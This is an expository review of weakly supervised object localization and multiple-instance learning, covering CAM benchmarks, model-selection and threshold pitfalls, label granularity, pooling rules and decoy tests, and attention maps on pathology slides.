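Choe and colleagues also tested whether the progress was real, in the same 2020 paper as their lemma on ducks and water, which shows how image labels can leave the outline undetermined. They compared CAM and its five successors on three network architectures and three datasets: ImageNet, CUB and 100 classes from the photo collection OpenImages. They trained each of the 54 combinations with 30 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate and how much to erase, which took about 9,000 GPU hours in total.

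The researchers chose among these settings for every method using the same small set of photos with known object locations, with 10 photos per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. They then scored each method on separate test photos at its own best threshold. They always used the map for the correct class, to keep classification errors out of the results. For ImageNet and CUB, the score is the percentage of correct boxes. For OpenImages, it measures how well the map separates object pixels from background pixels across all thresholds.

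CAM averaged 63.8. The best of the later methods, HaS, gained 0.2.

| Method | Change from CAM, best checkpoint | Change from CAM, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| HaS | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| CutMix | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| ADL | −0.1 | −1.8 |
| ACoL | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −1.1 | −0.9 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The last column comes from the longer journal version, in which Choe and colleagues evaluated each model at the end of training and slightly changed the scoring. CAM's average in that version was 64.5, higher than that of any later method. Individual results varied widely. For example, HaS raised CAM's score on birds by about 5 points with two of the architectures and lowered it by 4.4 with the third.

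Two baselines put CAM's score in context. The first assumes that photographers centre their subjects, so it places a round blob at the centre of the image, whatever the photo shows. It scored 52.3. CAM, which relies on training with image labels, scored only about 11 points higher.

The other baseline, a model trained directly on the few photos with known object locations, scored 75.7. The WSOL methods used those photos only to choose settings. The baseline's advantage over CAM was largest on birds, where it scored 92.0 against 68.8. Every CUB photo shows a bird, so even one photo with a known location per species gives the model 200 examples of what a bird looks like. On ImageNet, where the classes vary far more, the gap was much smaller, at 66.3 against 63.5.

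The first version of this baseline trained on all the photos with marked object locations, leaving none for choosing its settings, which might have made the comparison unfair. When Choe and colleagues corrected this, the baseline's average score fell to 72.3, still well above CAM's 64.5. The corrected baseline overtook CAM with one such photo per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with three on ImageNet.

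The result has held up on newer data. Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, built iNatLoc500, a dataset of 500 animal species, and tested the same six methods on it. CAM scored 60.2 and the best successor 60.7, while an object detector trained on 25 photos per species with bounding boxes scored 83.6. The comparison shows that boxes are more useful as training data than for choosing settings. It doesn't show that a few boxes can replace image labels, because the detector, like the WSOL methods, started from a network trained on ImageNet's class labels.

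### How location labels got in

If the later methods were no better than CAM, tuning settings on known object positions explains part of their published gains. One such setting is the threshold, which the CAM paper fixed at 20% of the map's highest value and the CutMix paper at 15%. The HaS paper chose its threshold by looking at a few results, and the SPG paper searched systematically over possible values. Choe and colleagues could not determine from the published code which threshold ACoL or SPG had used.

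A fixed threshold can also make a flatter map look like a better one. Suppose an erasing method changes the scores in the four duck cells from 13, 6, 2 and 1 to 8, 8, 3 and 3, leaving the total at 22. At a threshold of 20%, the new map marks the whole duck and the old one marks a third of the box, but at 5% the old map marks the whole duck too. Choe and colleagues observed this pattern in real maps. HaS and ACoL spread the scores from a duck's face over its body, but the boxes were about equally good when each method used its best threshold.

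The usual measure of success also produced apparent gains, because it required both the class and the box to be correct. In the journal version's experiments, HaS and ACoL improved classification by 2.8 and 2.3 points over CAM, so they would have scored higher on that measure even if their maps had been identical to CAM's.

The remaining settings also affected how well methods located objects. With randomly chosen settings, two thirds of the models for CUB located birds less well than the blob at the centre of the photo. Methods with more settings could gain more from tuning them on known locations. Choe and colleagues found that erasing methods located objects better with settings that made them erase less.

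The choice of checkpoint is easier to overlook. In their first comparison, Choe and colleagues kept the checkpoint that performed best on the photos with marked object locations. They later recommended using the last checkpoint instead, because localization performance fluctuates so much early in training that a peak may be noise.

### Localization and classification during training

The models that Choe and colleagues selected for localization were sometimes poor classifiers. One CAM model drew a correct box around the bird in 71.1% of the test photos but identified the species correctly in only 26.8%. It came from an early stage of training, before the classifier had learned to tell the species apart.

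*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) tracks localization and classification through training on CUB. Localization rose during the first epochs (passes through the training photos), then fell and levelled off. Classification kept improving and peaked near the end. Someone with only image labels would naturally keep the model with the best classification accuracy, but by then localization has declined.

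The study measured the effect of model selection by training eight methods, each with at least 180 combinations of settings, and selecting models in different ways. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on test photos for four of the methods.

| Method | Birds, selected by class accuracy | Birds, selected with true boxes | ImageNet, selected by class accuracy | ImageNet, selected with true boxes |
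|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 29.4 | 70.4 | 46.8 | 64.1 |
| ACoL | 34.9 | 74.6 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| ADL | 37.2 | 75.8 | 44.2 | 65.3 |
| SAT | 70.2 | 91.3 | 66.2 | 70.1 |

Selecting models by class accuracy more than halved CAM's score on birds, but the drop can't be attributed entirely to the choice of model, because the method of setting the threshold seems to have changed as well. For the models selected by class accuracy, Murtaza and colleagues seem to have set the threshold automatically with Otsu's method, which splits a map's values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. For the others, they used the threshold that worked best on the test photos.

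Another of their experiments suggests that the threshold accounts for much of the gap. They replaced the true boxes with rough ones from selective search, a method that groups similar neighbouring pixels without learning. CAM models selected with these boxes still correctly located 61.2% of the birds at the best test threshold. When the rough boxes were also used to set the threshold, the score fell to 22.8%. For SAT, it fell from 91.3% to 28.0%.

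Even after full training, the maps seldom miss the bird. Murtaza and colleagues trained a classifier on CUB until its accuracy stopped improving, and the highest point of its map fell inside the true box in 98.0% of test photos. On ImageNet, the figure was 89.0%. Birds fill a good part of most CUB photos, so placing one point inside the box is much easier than drawing the box. A classifier can put its peak on nearly every bird and still give poor boxes for most of them, because the image labels do not specify how far the marked region should extend.

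At least part of the early peak in localization seems to be real, although Choe and colleagues thought it was noise. If it were only noise, selecting a model at its peak on one set of photos would not help on another. But the CAM model that Murtaza and colleagues selected using separate bird photos located 70.4% of the test birds correctly, exactly as many as the best model they could find by checking the test photos directly.

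A plausible cause of the decline in localization is that the networks start with ImageNet features that separate animals from backgrounds. Training on bird species may then shift the weights towards the details that distinguish one species from another. No experiment here isolates that mechanism, and the decline isn't universal. Localization improved with training in most of the cases that Choe and colleagues plotted, and Cole and colleagues found that ten epochs gave better localization than two on iNatLoc500.

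### What newer methods changed

SAT (2023), the newest method in the table, runs on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. So do TS-CAM (2021) and SCM (2022), which Murtaza and colleagues also tested. With true boxes available for selection, all three located about 90% of the birds, roughly 20 points more than CAM. The conclusion that nothing had improved on CAM therefore no longer holds for birds. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the methods themselves, because CAM ran on an older type of network in this comparison.

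Progress on ImageNet was smaller. SAT gained 6 points over CAM, TS-CAM gained less than 3, and SCM did slightly worse than CAM. SAT reached 70.1%, slightly above the 68.7% for the best of Choe and colleagues' models trained directly on ten located photos per class. On birds, the directly trained model was still ahead, with 94.0%.

The newer methods still depend on location labels for model selection. When the models were selected without true bounding boxes, SAT lost 21 points on birds and TS-CAM lost 50. According to Murtaza and colleagues, SAT's public code used the test set to choose the model, three years after Choe and colleagues had criticized the practice.

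They propose letting another model supply approximate boxes for the validation photos. They tried CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and texts from the internet, and a region proposal network, which learns from boxes around many kinds of objects. When CLIP's boxes were used to choose both the model and the threshold, CAM scored 68.0% on birds and 63.9% on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% and 63.9% with true boxes. Users therefore don't have to draw boxes themselves. But the missing information about extent now comes from captions or from boxes that someone drew for a different dataset, so the result doesn't show that the original image labels were sufficient.

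### Species, orders and phyla

The same photo can carry the label "great horned owl", "bird" or "animal". Cole and colleagues used iNatLoc500 to test which level of label detail is best for localization. Each of its 500 species has a known genus, family, order, class and phylum, so they could relabel the same 138,000 training photos at each level and retrain the network. Each score is the percentage of correct boxes, averaged over a loose, a medium and a strict definition of "correct".

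| Labels | Number of categories | CAM | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| Family | 184 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Order | 61 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Class | 18 | 65.2 | 64.1 |
| Phylum | 5 | 60.3 | 61.1 |

Training with order labels instead of species labels raised CAM's score by about 5 points, ten times the difference between CAM and its best successor at the species level. Across five training runs, the scores at each level had a standard deviation of at most about 0.8, so chance doesn't explain the gain. The researchers found similar improvements on CUB and an aircraft dataset, but none on ImageNet, perhaps because its categories don't form levels of comparable detail.

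Coarser labels help because more parts of an animal predict them well. Suppose ten equally common species of one order share the same brown plumage, and one of them also has a red patch on its wing. With species labels, the brown plumage predicts the right species only 10% of the time, while the red patch predicts it every time. If the label is the order, both predict it equally well, so relying on the red patch rather than the rest of the bird does not improve accuracy.

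The background becomes more useful when the network has only five phyla to tell apart. Cole and colleagues found that maps at this level broke into many separate pieces and had less of their activation on the animal. They suspect that the network relied on general features of the scene, such as land or water. Classification was excellent at the phylum level, so a user could not have told from the accuracy that localization had got worse.

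They found that the predicted boxes tended to be too large, and came closer to the true size as the labels became coarser. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account of why CAM fails, in which species labels make the map shrink to a small distinctive part, such as the head, because the boxes would then be too small. The boxes may be too large because a map with a sharp peak needs a low threshold to include the rest of the animal, and a low threshold also lets in background.

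Coarser labels also reduced the amount of data needed. With 50 photos per family, or 9,200 in total, CAM did as well as it had with species labels on all 138,000.

The benefit comes from training with coarse labels, and combining a species classifier's maps doesn't reproduce it. When Cole and colleagues averaged those maps over all species of the same order, the score fell from 60.2 to 55.0. Averaging over a whole phylum lowered it to 40.1, below the 42.8 for a blob at the centre of the image.

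### Other ways to read the same network

CAM is only one way to read an object's location from a network, so part of its error may come from the method rather than from what the network has learned. Many methods for explaining a classifier's decisions also give each pixel a score. The simplest calculates how much the class score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Choe and colleagues applied several of these methods to the networks they had used for CAM on OpenImages. CAM averaged 60.5 and the simple gradient 54.8. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over progressively darker versions of the photo, averaged 57.5. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photo gave 44.4, below the 46.7 of a blob at the centre. A map can accurately show which pixels affect a classifier's output and still outline the object poorly.

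In *Rethinking the Route Towards Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhang, Cao and Wu (2020) got much better results on birds with deep descriptor transformation, an existing readout that doesn't use class weights. It runs photos that share a label through a trained network and collects the feature values at every position. Principal component analysis then finds the combination of features that varies most across these positions, which is often the contrast between object and background. The method marks the positions where this combination is positive, so it needs no tuned threshold.

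Using the VGG16 network, the feature-based method located 84.6% of the birds in CUB, compared with 58.0% for CAM. Part of this gap may come from how the methods were tested. CAM's figure comes from its original settings, and Choe and colleagues got 71.1% from CAM with better settings and a similar network. Zhang and colleagues also gave the feature-based method photos at twice the usual resolution. Even so, the features appear to contain more information about a bird's extent than the class weights reveal. Similarly, Kolesnikov and Lampert's clusters separated trains from rails, which CAM had merged.

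On ImageNet, the two readouts were close, at 61.4% and 59.0%. The choice of network also made a large difference. With InceptionV3 instead of VGG16, the feature-based readout located only 51.8% of the birds, fewer than a blob placed at the centre of each photo did in Choe and colleagues' tests.

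## How the pooling rule decides what is learned about single instances

In class activation mapping (CAM), the score for an image is the average of its position scores, so training on image labels also adjusts the position scores. Many multiple instance learning (MIL) models combine instances in ways that don't preserve this connection between labels and instance scores. They may label bags (groups of instances) just as accurately, but training doesn't constrain their scores for single instances.

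### Five pooling rules

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, sort current models by five pooling rules. In all five, a network f turns each instance xᵢ into a list of features, and a classifier p turns features into a score or probability. The last three rules also use attention, which gives each instance a positive weight aᵢ. The weights add up to 1 within a bag and change during training like the rest of the model.

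| Rule | Prediction for a bag of n instances |
|---|---|
| Instance pooling | max p(f(xᵢ)), or (1/n) Σ p(f(xᵢ)) |
| Embedding pooling | p(max f(xᵢ)), or p((1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)) |
| Attention pooling | p(Σ aᵢ f(xᵢ)) |
| Additive pooling | Σ p(aᵢ f(xᵢ)) |
| Conjunctive pooling | Σ aᵢ p(f(xᵢ)) |

Suppose a tissue slide is cut into ten patches, one of which shows tumour. If instance pooling takes the maximum, the label "tumour" requires only one patch to score high, and the other nine can have any score. A healthy slide requires all ten to score low. If pooling averages the patch probabilities instead, perfect patch scores, 1 for the tumour and 0 for the rest, give the slide a probability of only 0.1. To reach 0.9 with the tumour patch at 1, the nine healthy patches would have to average 0.89, so the loss on this slide pushes the model towards wrong answers for them. CAM avoids this problem by averaging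 unbounded scores and then converting the average to a probability, so one very high score can decide the label.

Embedding pooling merges the features before applying p, so training evaluates p only on merged features. Suppose a single feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, and slides with cancer have one to three tumour patches out of ten. The averages are 0 for healthy slides and 0.1 to 0.3 for slides with cancer. A tumour patch alone has the value 1, which no slide's average reaches. If p is linear, its score keeps rising beyond 0.3 and the patch scores high, but if p has hidden layers, the slide labels don't determine its score at 1.

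Attention pooling has the same gap, although it narrows when nearly all the weight falls on one patch, because the merged features then resemble that patch's own. According to *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), most attention-based models use the weights as a proxy for instance labels. But a weight measures how much a patch contributes to the merged features, not whether it shows tumour. The weights add up to 1 even on a healthy slide, so at least one patch there must have a weight at or above the average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also warns that the standard MIL rule places no direct constraint on the weights, which can lead to degenerate solutions.

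Additive pooling splits the slide's score exactly into one contribution per patch. These contributions accurately show how the model reached that score, but the loss constrains only their sum. Each contribution also includes the weight aᵢ, which depends on the rest of the slide, so the same patch can score differently on another slide.

Conjunctive pooling scores each patch from its own features and uses attention only to average the scores. To keep the loss low, the patches with the most weight must agree with the slide's label. A patch with a weight of 0.001 is almost unconstrained, since its score can change the slide's probability by at most 0.001. *EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) studies an extreme case, in which one function selects a single "active" instance and another gives the value that becomes the bag's label, so the values of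 all the other instances have no effect on the label. Attention pooling approaches this case as the weights concentrate on one instance.

### A correctly labelled bag with wrong instance scores

Many recent models let instances exchange information before pooling. TransMIL, for example, uses a transformer to update each patch's features with information from the other patches. After this update, the features stored for the tumour patch may no longer describe that patch.

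A bag of two patches is enough to show the problem. The tumour patch starts with a feature value of 1 and the healthy patch with 0. The three models in the table differ only in how much of each patch's mixed feature, h, comes from the other patch. Attention weights are proportional to e^(5h), and the classifier is p(h) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(h − 0.5))). In each pair of numbers, the tumour patch comes first.

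| Share taken from the other patch | Features | Attention weights | Patch probabilities | Bag probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 80% | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.99 |

All three models label this bag correctly, and they also give 0.01 to a bag of two healthy patches and 0.99 to a bag of two tumour patches. The models with 0% and 100% mixing have the same loss on every bag, because pooling receives the same two numbers in a different order. Yet the model with 100% mixing gets both patches wrong. Its attention weights are wrong in the same way as its patch probabilities, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

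With fully mixed features, conjunctive pooling also gives the bag a probability of 0.99 and both patches the wrong scores. Whether an instance's features still describe that instance matters as much as the pooling rule.

Training can also strengthen a wrong choice. Let zᵢ be a patch's score before conversion to a probability, S = Σ aᵢzᵢ the bag's score, and sᵢ the number from which attention computes the patch's weight, so that aᵢ is proportional to e^(sᵢ). Then

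∂S/∂sᵢ = aᵢ(zᵢ − S).

Training on a positive bag raises S, so it increases the attention on patches that score above S and reduces it on the others. In the model with 100% mixing, the healthy patch has a score of 5, the tumour patch −5 and the bag 4.93, so further training moves even more attention to the healthy patch.

Du, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space*, derive a similar result for models with many classes. They point out that attention becomes especially unreliable when the features keep changing during training. They trained an attention model, including its whole feature network, on bags of CIFAR-100 images (small photos in 100 classes). The network started from ImageNet features and at first classified single images better than chance, but its accuracy on them had fallen to chance by the end of training.

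### Conditions for learning about instances

Jang and Kwon ask which pooling rules guarantee that a model that learns to label bags also learns to label instances. They use the standard probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. A model's risk is its expected loss on new data, and an algorithm counts as a learner if, with high probability, it produces a model whose risk is within a small margin of the lowest possible.

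When a bag's instances are independent, their condition is that the lowest possible bag risk equals the sum of the lowest possible risks for the instances. When instances may depend on each other, it has to equal a weighted sum:

min R(bag) = Σ αᵢ min R(instance i), with weights αᵢ that add up to 1.

They also derive the necessary condition that information from outside an instance must not allow any prediction rule for that instance that its own features could not support.

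By these conditions, embedding pooling fails because it predicts from merged features. Attention and additive pooling fail because, before classification, they multiply each instance's features by a weight that depends on the whole bag. Instance pooling succeeds when instances are independent, but it has no weights, so it can't represent relationships between dependent instances. Jang and Kwon conclude that only conjunctive pooling learns instances in both cases.

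Even conjunctive models lose this guarantee if their features contain context. Jang and Kwon found that earlier conjunctive models either used recurrent networks, which carry information along a sequence, or added each instance's position to its features. Neither kind of model meets their conditions for learning about single instances.

Jang and Kwon tested the theory on bags of ten handwritten MNIST digits. A bag has label 1 if it contains both a 3 and a 5, label 2 if it contains a 1 but no 7, label 3 if it contains both a 1 and a 7, and label 0 otherwise. Plain instance pooling did badly even at predicting bag labels. The macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights all classes equally, was 0.33 for mi-Net, which takes the highest instance score. It was 0.23 for CausalMIL, which tries to isolate the features that cause an instance's label before pooling the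 instances' predictions. Attention MIL, the basic attention-pooling model, reached 0.77, and the conjunctive model reached 0.75. The labels depend on combinations of digits, which are hard to express as a maximum of single-digit scores.

A second experiment compared performance on bags and on single digits using AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

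| Model | Pooling | AUROC, bags | AUROC, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | attention | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Loss-Attention | attention | 0.957 | 0.795 |
| SA-AbMILP | attention | 0.955 | 0.546 |
| TransMIL | attention | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive MIL | additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive MIL | conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL had the highest score on bags but was barely better than guessing on digits. The conjunctive model scored 0.016 lower than TransMIL on bags and 0.415 higher on digits. The two models with the lowest digit scores, TransMIL and SA-AbMILP, both mix information between instances before pooling. Attention MIL and Loss-Attention also use attention pooling, but without that mixing, and their digit scores were much higher. The mixing may therefore lower digit scores more than attention pooling does.

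Two further results fit this explanation. When Jang and Kwon made the attention weights more even, the additive model's digit AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while the conjunctive model's stayed near 0.95. When additive pooling uses equal weights, the rest of the bag has less influence on each instance's score.

They also tried adding context to a conjunctive model for time series, using artificial web-traffic data with labels for single time points. Without context, the model's ranking of the time points scored 0.676, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.714 when a recurrent network fed only the attention weights, but fell to 0.523 when it fed only the predictions. Context can therefore help a model weight instances, as long as it isn't added to the features used to score them.

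### What the theorems say about true instance labels

The theorems are weaker than they sound, because Jang and Kwon define an instance's risk by comparing its prediction with the bag's label. An algorithm that is "learnable for instances" in this sense is good at guessing the bag's label from one instance, which can be a very different task from labelling the instance correctly.

In the earlier example of independent bags of ten, 10% of all instances are positive, and a negative instance is in a positive bag 61% of the time. A model that labels every instance correctly therefore disagrees with the bag's label on about 55% of instances (0.9 × 61%). A model that calls every instance positive disagrees only when the bag is negative, which is 35% of the time, so this useless model has the lower risk under Jang and Kwon's definition.

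The definition works better for ranking. By this definition, the best model that outputs probabilities gives 1 to positive instances and 0.61 to negative ones. It ranks them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 would mark them all as positive. Jang and Kwon's conjunctive model had a digit AUROC of 0.952 but a macro-F1 of 0.643. A badly placed threshold could explain part of that difference.

The proof for conjunctive pooling also has a gap. It treats the loss on a weighted average of predictions as equal to the weighted average of their losses, but these generally differ for the usual logarithmic loss. If two instances in a positive bag have equal weights and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bag's probability is 0.5 and its loss is 0.693, while the average of the two instances' losses is 1.204.

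A pooling rule also cannot supply information that the labels lack. In the four train photos, a conjunctive model could fit every label by scoring and attending to the rails instead of the trains. The claim that only conjunctive pooling learns true instance labels therefore depends on the experiments. In the digit experiments, Jang and Kwon averaged ten training runs per model but gave no error bars. They also drew each bag's digits at random, so no two digits tended to appear together the way trains and rails do. The bags were "dependent" only in that their labels depended on combinations of digits.

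A second laboratory has also found the weakness of attention pooling. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (*LadderMIL*, 2025) repeated the digit experiment with CLAM-SB, another attention model. It reached an AUROC of 0.924 on bags but 0.476 on digits, slightly worse than guessing. They did not test a conjunctive model.

### A decoy in every negative bag

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, looked for a different fault, in which a model labels a bag positive because an instance is absent. The standard MIL rule does not allow this. For example, if a hospital's scanner leaves a mark on every healthy slide, a model could learn to report cancer whenever the mark is missing, and it would fail at a hospital with another scanner. Raff and Holt point out that in computer security, attackers can exploit the same weakness by adding harmless content to a malicious file.

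The test is modelled on a unit test, a small check that programmers use to catch a specific error. Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Background instances have numbers around 0 and occur in every bag. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose numbers either spread more widely around 0 or centre on 1. During training, every negative bag contains a decoy whose numbers are all close to −10, and no positive bag does. In the test bags, the decoys are in the positive bags instead.

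Raff and Holt show by enumeration that two rules separate the training bags:

- a bag is positive if it contains a positive instance;
- a bag is positive if it contains no decoy.

The rule based on positive instances and the decoy rule both fit the training labels, but on the test bags the first is always right and the decoy rule is always wrong. Combinations of the two, such as requiring a positive instance and no decoy, also fit the training labels. But a test AUROC of 0, where every negative bag scores above every positive one, means the decoy completely outweighed the positive instances.

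Each deep model trained on 100,000 bags. Four popular models reached a training AUROC of 1.0 but a test AUROC of 0.0: TransMIL, a basic attention-pooling model, a graph neural network and MI-Net, which pools features and is distinct from mi-Net. Their test accuracy was also zero. The two models that follow the standard rule, mi-Net and CausalMIL, scored at least 0.998 in training and 1.0 on the test.

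Raff and Holt count a fifth model, based on Hopfield networks, among the failures. Their criterion for failure requires better-than-chance performance in training and worse-than-chance performance on the test. The Hopfield model's training AUROC was only 0.495, just below chance, so it had learned almost nothing, and its result shows little about which rule it would tend to learn.

mi-Net passed because it pools by taking a maximum. Adding an instance can't lower a maximum, so a decoy can't make a bag more negative. A decoy can do so in models that pool features. In a bag of ten with equal weights, one decoy moves the average of every feature by about −1, while a positive instance centred on 1 moves it by only 0.1. A classifier that takes the average as input can use either change.

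Conjunctive pooling lacks this protection as well. A conjunctive model could score the decoy 0 and every other instance 1, and give the decoy nearly all the attention whenever it appears. The bag's score would then be close to 0 with a decoy and 1 without. Raff and Holt did not test such a model, but the formula allows it to learn the rule they want to exclude, so its instance scores can be wrong even though each depends only on its own instance.

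### Tests that a wrong model can pass

Raff and Holt stress that passing their test doesn't prove that a model follows the MIL rule. SIL, an older method, passed with an AUROC of 0.998 even though it ignores the rule by design and trains on single instances, each given its bag's label. They also built two tests for a more general rule, under which a bag is positive only if it contains enough instances of each of several kinds.

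Both require two kinds of instance to be present. The first also includes the decoy. In the second, negative training bags contain one or two copies of a single kind, while negative test bags contain 35 to 40, so a model that only counts will classify them as positive. The table shows test AUROC on all three tests.

| Model | Standard rule, with decoy | Two kinds, with decoy | Two kinds, changed counts |
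|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |

The attention-pooling model solved the second test perfectly, but its result on the first shows that nothing in its design prevents it from using a decoy. TransMIL solved the third test but failed both tests with decoys. Neither is a valid model for the general rule, which includes the standard rule as a special case. mi-Net's failure on the second test is less troubling, because it was not designed for labels that require two kinds of instance.

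These results also explain why the two groups of researchers recommend different models. Raff and Holt suggest starting with mi-Net or CausalMIL, the models that did worst on Jang and Kwon's digit bags. One of the digit labels was "a 1 but no 7", so the absence of a 7 was a legitimate reason for the label, and a model restricted to the standard rule should fail there. The right pooling rule therefore depends on how the bags were labeled, and a good bag score on one dataset isn't enough to identify it.

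### What newer designs cost

A model that respects the standard rule gives up any accuracy that other models gain by breaking it. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more flexible model, VSA-MIL, to reduce this loss. The model converts every patch into one of a small set of standard vectors and compares it with several learned "concept" vectors. For each concept, it keeps the best match in the bag, and it bases the label on the weakest of these matches. Adding a patch can't weaken any best match, so it can't turn a positive bag negative.

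The pseudocode in the paper instead takes the best concept for each patch and then the minimum over patches, which would lose this property. Dhrubo and colleagues report that their model passes all of Raff and Holt's tests. On medical images, they compared it with CausalMIL and with DSMIL, an attention-based model that can break the rule. The figures are bag-level AUROC.

| Images | CausalMIL | VSA-MIL | DSMIL |
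|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node slides | 0.740 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Lung cancer slides | 0.954 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| Mammograms | 0.701 | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Brain tumour scans | 0.722 | 0.870 | 0.984 |
| Prostate slides | 0.857 | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| Brain haemorrhage scans | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.960 |

On average, CausalMIL scored 0.112 below DSMIL, and VSA-MIL scored only 0.026 below. VSA-MIL's accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower on average. The loss in performance from following the rule may be larger, because Dhrubo and colleagues left out many methods that score higher by breaking it. They argue that such scores may come from cues that won't work outside the laboratory, but they didn't test the models on data from other hospitals. They also illustrated the model's instance predictions with pictures instead of measuring their accuracy.

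Wu and colleagues kept attention pooling and added training on single instances. Once the model can label bags, their method takes the 5% of patches with the most attention in each bag and gives them the bag's label. It then trains the attention network to predict those labels from single patches. If performance on bags stops improving, the method gradually extends the selection to as much as 20%.

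With this addition, CLAM-SB's AUROC on digits rose from 0.476 to 0.865, while its bag AUROC stayed at about 0.925. On lymph node slides, AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.940 for patches and from 0.905 to 0.953 for whole slides. Training the full model took 2.2 seconds per epoch with bag labels alone and between 5.2 and 9.8 seconds with the extra step.

The method works only if attention already favours the right patches. If 1% of a slide is tumour, at least four in five of the patches the method labels "tumour" at the 5% setting are healthy. On artificial slides assembled from photos of different tissues, the model labelled every slide correctly, but its AUROC on single patches was only 0.605. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that their method learns instances, but they prove only that it meets one of Jang and Kwon's necessary conditions, which isn't enough to guarantee the result.

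Du and colleagues address the unstable features in their CIFAR experiment. Their model makes several altered copies of each image, infers the most likely class from its predictions for all of them, and learns to predict that class for every copy. It also bases attention on predicted classes instead of raw features. They report accuracy within 5% of a model trained on instance labels, and results competitive with the best existing models on standard MIL benchmarks. As in Wu and colleagues' method, the extra labels come from the model itself, so they can make its guesses more consistent but aren't evidence that the guesses are right.

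Scoring instances separately also hurts performance when the label depends on neighbouring instances. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2025) measures this effect on artificial bags of 15 to 45 instances. In each positive bag, three adjacent instances had a slightly raised value in one of their 768 features. Because the researchers designed the data, they could calculate the best AUROC any model could achieve.

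With 10,000 training bags, models with maximum, average and attention pooling all scored at least 0.04 below that optimum. TransMIL, which can combine information across instances, was at least 0.03 below it. Smooth attention, which makes the features of neighbouring instances more alike, came within 0.014. Smoothing also moves information from a positive instance to its neighbours, so it could blur the edges of a region even as it improves prediction of the bag label. Harvey and colleagues measured only performance on bags, so their results don't show whether this happens.

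With its parameters set by hand, TransMIL came close to the optimum, so the pooling rule allowed a much better solution than the one training produced.

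## What slide-level labels teach models about tissue

Digital pathology is one of the main uses of multiple-instance learning. A scanned tissue slide is too large for a neural network to process at once, and it is usually labelled only with a diagnosis. For some public collections, pathologists have also outlined the tumours, so researchers can check which tissue a model trained on diagnoses responds to.

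### From patches to a diagnosis

Software first removes the empty background and cuts the tissue image into patches, for example 512 by 512 pixels each. An encoder, a network trained earlier on other images, turns each patch into a list of numbers, often 2,048 long. A much smaller network then scores the patches, pools them and predicts the diagnosis.

The slide labels train only this smaller network. The encoder stays frozen because the slides would otherwise not fit into a graphics processor's memory (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Sm*). Any difference between tumour and healthy tissue must therefore already be present in the encoder's numbers, and the slide labels can only teach the smaller network which differences matter.

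*Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known early example of training on whole slides without outlines. Attention pooling is now the usual choice, and many researchers read its weights as a map of the tumour.

### Patch scores and pathologists' outlines

Castro-Macías and colleagues tested how good these maps are. They used slide labels to train ten methods on two slide collections, five times each. CAMELYON16 has 400 slides of lymph nodes, some containing breast cancer that has spread there. PANDA has about 10,500 slides of prostate biopsies. The researchers then compared each method's patch scores, usually its attention values, with the outlines.

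Unlike AUROC, the F1 score in the table depends on a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each method on validation data.

| Method | CAMELYON16 slides, AUROC | CAMELYON16 patches, AUROC | CAMELYON16 patches, F1 | PANDA slides, AUROC | PANDA patches, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention MIL | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.766 | 0.933 | 0.768 |
| CLAM | 0.960 | 0.849 | 0.821 | 0.893 | 0.727 |
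| DSMIL | 0.947 | 0.760 | 0.654 | 0.921 | 0.765 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.983 | 0.884 | 0.742 | 0.940 | 0.795 |
| SmAP | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.840 | 0.943 | 0.799 |
| TransMIL | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.127 | 0.933 | 0.751 |
| SETMIL | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.134 | 0.974 | 0.774 |
| GTP | 0.748 | 0.442 | 0.037 | 0.949 | 0.768 |
| CAMIL | 0.984 | 0.742 | 0.479 | 0.938 | 0.785 |
| SmTAP | 0.976 | 0.789 | 0.600 | 0.946 | 0.790 |

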